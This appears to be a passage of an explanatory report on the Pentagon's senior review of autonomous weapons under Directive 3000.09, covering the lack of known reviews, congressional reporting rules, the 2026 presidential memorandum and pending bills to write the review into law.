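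American weapons in 2019 appeared to fall just short of the threshold for review. The Center for Public Integrity reported that they were a few modifications away from acting without human approval, and current and former officials said that the review procedures had received a lot of attention inside the Pentagon. The official who briefed civil society groups in January 2023 said that the department was always discussing whether particular weapons "maybe should or should not be reviewed". So people had the rule in mind when deciding what to build, at least by then.

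Horowitz defends the review on similar grounds, as a reminder to senior leaders to take an extra look at weapons that might "raise eyebrows", and also argues that putting weapons through the process will give troops more confidence in them. That second benefit depends on the Pentagon holding reviews.

But a town could also end up with nine-story buildings because people there dislike tall buildings, or because they wrongly believe the law forbids a tenth story. Freedberg's officers resemble the first group, and Murray perhaps belonged to both. To credit the hearing, you would want to find a developer who planned twelve stories and cut the design to nine to avoid the hearing. The equivalent would be a weapon that a service redesigned or dropped because of the senior review. None of the officials, reporters or critics in this debate has named one.

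### What zero reviews can prove

If the services had wanted non-exempt autonomous weapons, understood the policy and found the review routine, they would almost certainly have completed at least one review in ten years. A count of zero makes that combination very unlikely.

It does little to separate the remaining explanations. Evidence favors one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first, and a strong deterrent, an absence of demand and an easily avoided rule all make zero reviews very likely. Someone who thought the rule was tough before learning the number has no reason to change their mind, and neither does someone who thought it was toothless. Other facts would help more:

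| Explanation | What would set it apart | What is public about the first decade |
|---|---|---|
| The military didn't want such weapons | Planning documents that reject autonomy for reasons unrelated to the review | General statements by officials |
| The bar deterred applicants | A program that a service redesigned or dropped to avoid the review | No named case |
| Officials thought the weapons were banned | A non-exempt proposal that someone turned down as forbidden | Murray's remark, but no named proposal |
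| Nobody knew how to start | An office that wanted a review and couldn't get one going | Scharre's general account |
| Programs were exempt or experimental | A list of the candidates, with the reason each stayed out | A handful of examples |
| Someone granted a waiver | The waiver, or an official who confirms it | Nothing |
| Programs dodged the rule | A weapon in service that attacks targets no operator chose, outside the exemptions and without approval | No reports, according to Just Security, but no official denial either |

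The list of candidate weapons would be especially useful, because zero reviews out of two candidates would mean something very different from zero out of fifty. But the list may not exist, because before 2023 the directive did not require programs to record why they considered a weapon exempt, and in some cases there may be no paperwork.

Even a rush of applications after the January 2023 rewrite would not show whether confusion or lack of interest had kept the services away before. Clearer instructions should have brought in applications if confusion had been the main obstacle, and made no difference if the military simply didn't want these weapons. But demand was changing at the same time. Horowitz points out that the war in Ukraine had shown how useful AI-enabled weapons were when jamming cut drones off from their pilots.

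## Has any weapon been reviewed since 2023, and how could outsiders know?

Outsiders cannot tell whether any weapon has been through the senior review since January 2023. The Pentagon has not named one, but it has stopped saying that there were none, and one official's remark in August 2023 suggests that some kind of review had begun. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report approvals, refusals and waivers to the congressional defense committees, but the committees do not have to make this information public.

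### "We have started that process"

DefenseScoop spent months in 2023 asking Pentagon officials how they were applying the rewritten directive, and published the results that October. Michael Horowitz said at a technology summit that the new working group was "essentially a clearing house" for people unsure whether their weapon needed review. Horowitz added that there were always "lots of conversations" about different systems, but that the department couldn't comment on any particular one. A spokesperson gave much the same answer by email in September.

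Another official, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy and AI whom DefenseScoop did not name, went further at a defense technology conference in August, saying, "We have started that [3000.09] process." The expert was unsure how much more to say because the matter was "not unclassified", but said the department was putting the rigor of the new version into practice.

The "process" could be the senior review of a particular weapon, or just the working group's advice to a program office about whether it needed one. The comment about classification suggests that actual weapons were under review, since the working group and the procedure were already public. But a weapon that entered the process that summer didn't necessarily complete it. It could have turned out to be exempt, or the senior officials could have refused it.

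Even so, the remark makes it unsafe to say that no weapon has yet gone through the review. The last official statement to that effect dates from May 2022, more than four years ago, and demand for autonomous weapons has grown since then. In August 2023 Deputy Secretary Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other vehicles within two years. Hicks said these were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. But Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, found little dispute among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. It was unclear whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any for deployment, and a spokeswoman wouldn't say.

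There is still no weapon publicly known to have completed the review. In 2019 the Pentagon officially denied that any had, but since 2023 it has refused to answer, so the lack of a known case is now much weaker evidence of what it has done.

DefenseScoop eventually asked whether the refusal was official policy. The spokesperson said they had nothing to add "regarding systems that have gone through or are currently going through" the review. The spokesperson was probably echoing the question, not confirming that such systems exist. The Pentagon gave no reason for refusing to answer.

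### What the Pentagon has to tell Congress

Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defense policy bill, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The section does not require the Secretary to report what happens to any weapon under the directive.

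A year later lawmakers asked about the weapons themselves. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) described Pentagon officials as "tight-lipped" about which weapons they had reviewed and with what result. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act, the U.S. Congress's *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, requires a yearly report listing the weapons that senior officials have approved for use, those with a waiver, those under review, and those that failed to win approval. The report must give dates for the approvals and waivers. The requirement ends after 2029.

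Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, added a faster notice for waivers. The Secretary must write to the committees within 30 days of each waiver, describing the weapon, the rationale and how long the waiver should last. The rule is now section 130g of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance*. The Pentagon could no longer lawfully hide from Congress a waiver like the one Breaking Defense speculated might have been issued in the first decade.

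Section 1061 also extended the yearly report to legal reviews, so the Pentagon must now list any weapon for which it waives one. Read literally, the change might require the report to cover some weapons exempt from the senior review, because those still need a legal review.

These requirements leave some gaps:

| What happens to a weapon | What the committees should learn | What they might not learn |
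|---|---|---|
| Senior officials approve it for fielding | Its name and the date of approval | How well it met each requirement |
| Senior officials approve it for formal development only | Possibly nothing, once that review is over | That it passed the first stage |
| Senior officials refuse it | Its name | The reason |
| A service withdraws it before a decision | Its name, if it was under review when the Pentagon compiled the report | That the service gave up, and why |
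| The Deputy Secretary waives the review | The weapon, the rationale and the expected duration, within 30 days | Any later extension |
| Its program office decides that it is exempt | Perhaps that a legal review is under way | Why the office considered it exempt |

The most awkward gap concerns weapons still in development. Suppose the three officials approved a radar-hunting drone for formal development in 2024, and engineers were still testing it at the end of 2025. It would not yet be approved "for use", and it might not be under review, so the Pentagon could arguably leave it off all four lists. The committees would then receive an empty report even though a weapon had passed the first half of the senior review.

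The law also covers only "lethal" autonomous weapons, a term it doesn't define, while the directive's review isn't limited to lethal weapons. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon doesn't have to tell Congress when it extends a waiver past the expected date. Congress could lose track of an open-ended waiver, since each yearly report after the first covers only the time since the last one.

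That makes the first report, due on December 31, 2025, especially important for the claim about the first decade. It had to cover "all relevant time periods, as determined by the Secretary". If Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth counted from November 2012, the lists should include any approval or waiver from those years, with its date. If he counted only from the 2023 rewrite, the report would not help settle the claim, and no later report has to cover the earlier years.

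There is no public sign that the Pentagon delivered this report. The Congressional Research Service described the requirement in March 2026 without mentioning a report, and Basumallik and colleagues, writing in July, don't mention a delivered one either. In June, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still called the department "largely unforthcoming" about the review.

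The Pentagon may still have met the deadline. The law requires the report to be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex, but doesn't require anyone to publish it. The committees could have had the report for months. They could also have received a few unclassified pages, with all the names in the annex. The second report is due on December 31, 2026.

### The overdue rewrite

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that directs the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the yearly reviews are meant to keep up with "rapidly evolving" AI and ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the memorandum also directs the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI.

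An official in a hurry might well see three senior signatures as an unnecessary barrier. But Nguyen and Horowitz write in the introduction to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators. The senior review is internal to the Pentagon, so it could survive under that approach.

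Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth on June 12 to ask what analysis supported such a "compressed" schedule. Gallego worried about friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might close their bases or airspace to US forces after an accident. He also worried that an adversary might deliberately cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too hastily. He asked how the new directive would guard against these risks, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon organization, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. In the questions DefenseScoop reported, Gallego did not ask whether any weapon had been through the review.

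Gallego wanted answers by June 26. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS spoke to the senator the week after the letter. A Defense Department official told NOTUS in a statement that existing policies included "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but the 2023 directive doesn't require this.

The official may have meant only that a person decides whether to use the weapon. The statement can't be true if it means that an operator picks every target, because the Phalanx can select targets itself. Under either reading, it doesn't answer the question about reviews.

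The 90 days ended on September 3. Three months later, there was still no reliable report that the Pentagon had issued the new directive, so outsiders cannot tell whether the directive will keep the senior review. If officials signed a revision on time without publishing it, section 251 required them to notify the defense committees by early October. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new headquarters to run the military's drone efforts from October 2027, but does not connect the headquarters with the directive or the review.

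Dropping the senior review would also make the yearly reports to Congress much less useful. Section 1066 applies to the directive "or any successor document", but it only requires the Pentagon to report what happened under its review process, not to have one. If a lower-ranking official could approve a weapon alone, the list of weapons approved by senior officials might again be empty, this time because nobody needed their approval.

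### Putting a review into law

The Pentagon can easily rewrite a directive, and by mid-2026 several senators no longer wanted to rely on one. In January, Hegseth had ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, an AI company, refused to let the military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute drew attention to the directive but produced no information about reviews. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

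In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules for autonomous weapons to its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act, which it sent to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, writes that the draft would codify the existing review process. The draft largely follows a bill by Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but that bill, at least, would have changed the process quite a lot.

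Under the Coons-Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would verify a weapon at both stages, consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The policy under secretary would have no say. The bill would keep most of the checklist but drop the requirement for three signatures.

The bill is stricter in other ways. The first check would come before prototyping, so experimental status would no longer delay it for a project like Sea Mob, the Marine Corps' armed boats. Each verification would expire after three years. Weapons the Pentagon had exempted under the directive would also need review, unless they fit the bill's own exceptions, which still cover supervised defenses against incoming missiles.

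The committee's draft also goes beyond the directive on human control. Liang reports that weapons would have to include a way for people to intervene or end an attack. Horowitz's imagined air-combat missile, which nobody can overrule after launch, could pass the 2023 review but would seem to fail this test. The Coons-Reed bill offered a way out for weapons without continuous human monitoring. The Secretary would have to find, after a review, that the weapon was safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and then notify the defense committees. If no committee objected within 30 days, the weapon would be exempt. (Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes this exception as applying to weapons with continuous supervision, which is the wrong way round.)

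Neither the bill nor the committee's draft makes clear whether the Deputy Secretary could still waive the whole senior review. The bill contains no equivalent waiver, though it would let the research under secretary temporarily waive an updated legal review during a conflict. Basumallik and colleagues found that the committee's draft doesn't directly address the Deputy Secretary's power.

The House draft leaves much more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update the directive and require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. It would also extend the policy to AI that recommends targets or helps plan attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The senior review doesn't cover such software now because it isn't a weapon that picks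 its own targets.

A detailed law could quickly become outdated. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could set the rules to expire after a year or two, so that lawmakers would have to revisit them. Horowitz was not especially worried about the Pentagon's rewrite because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he still thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

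Just Security expected the two chambers to vote on a compromise in December or January. On October 22, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Even if it became law, the Coons-Reed bill would do little to inform the public. It would require a yearly report to the defense committees until 2037 on "the administration of this section", but would not require the report to name any weapons or be published.
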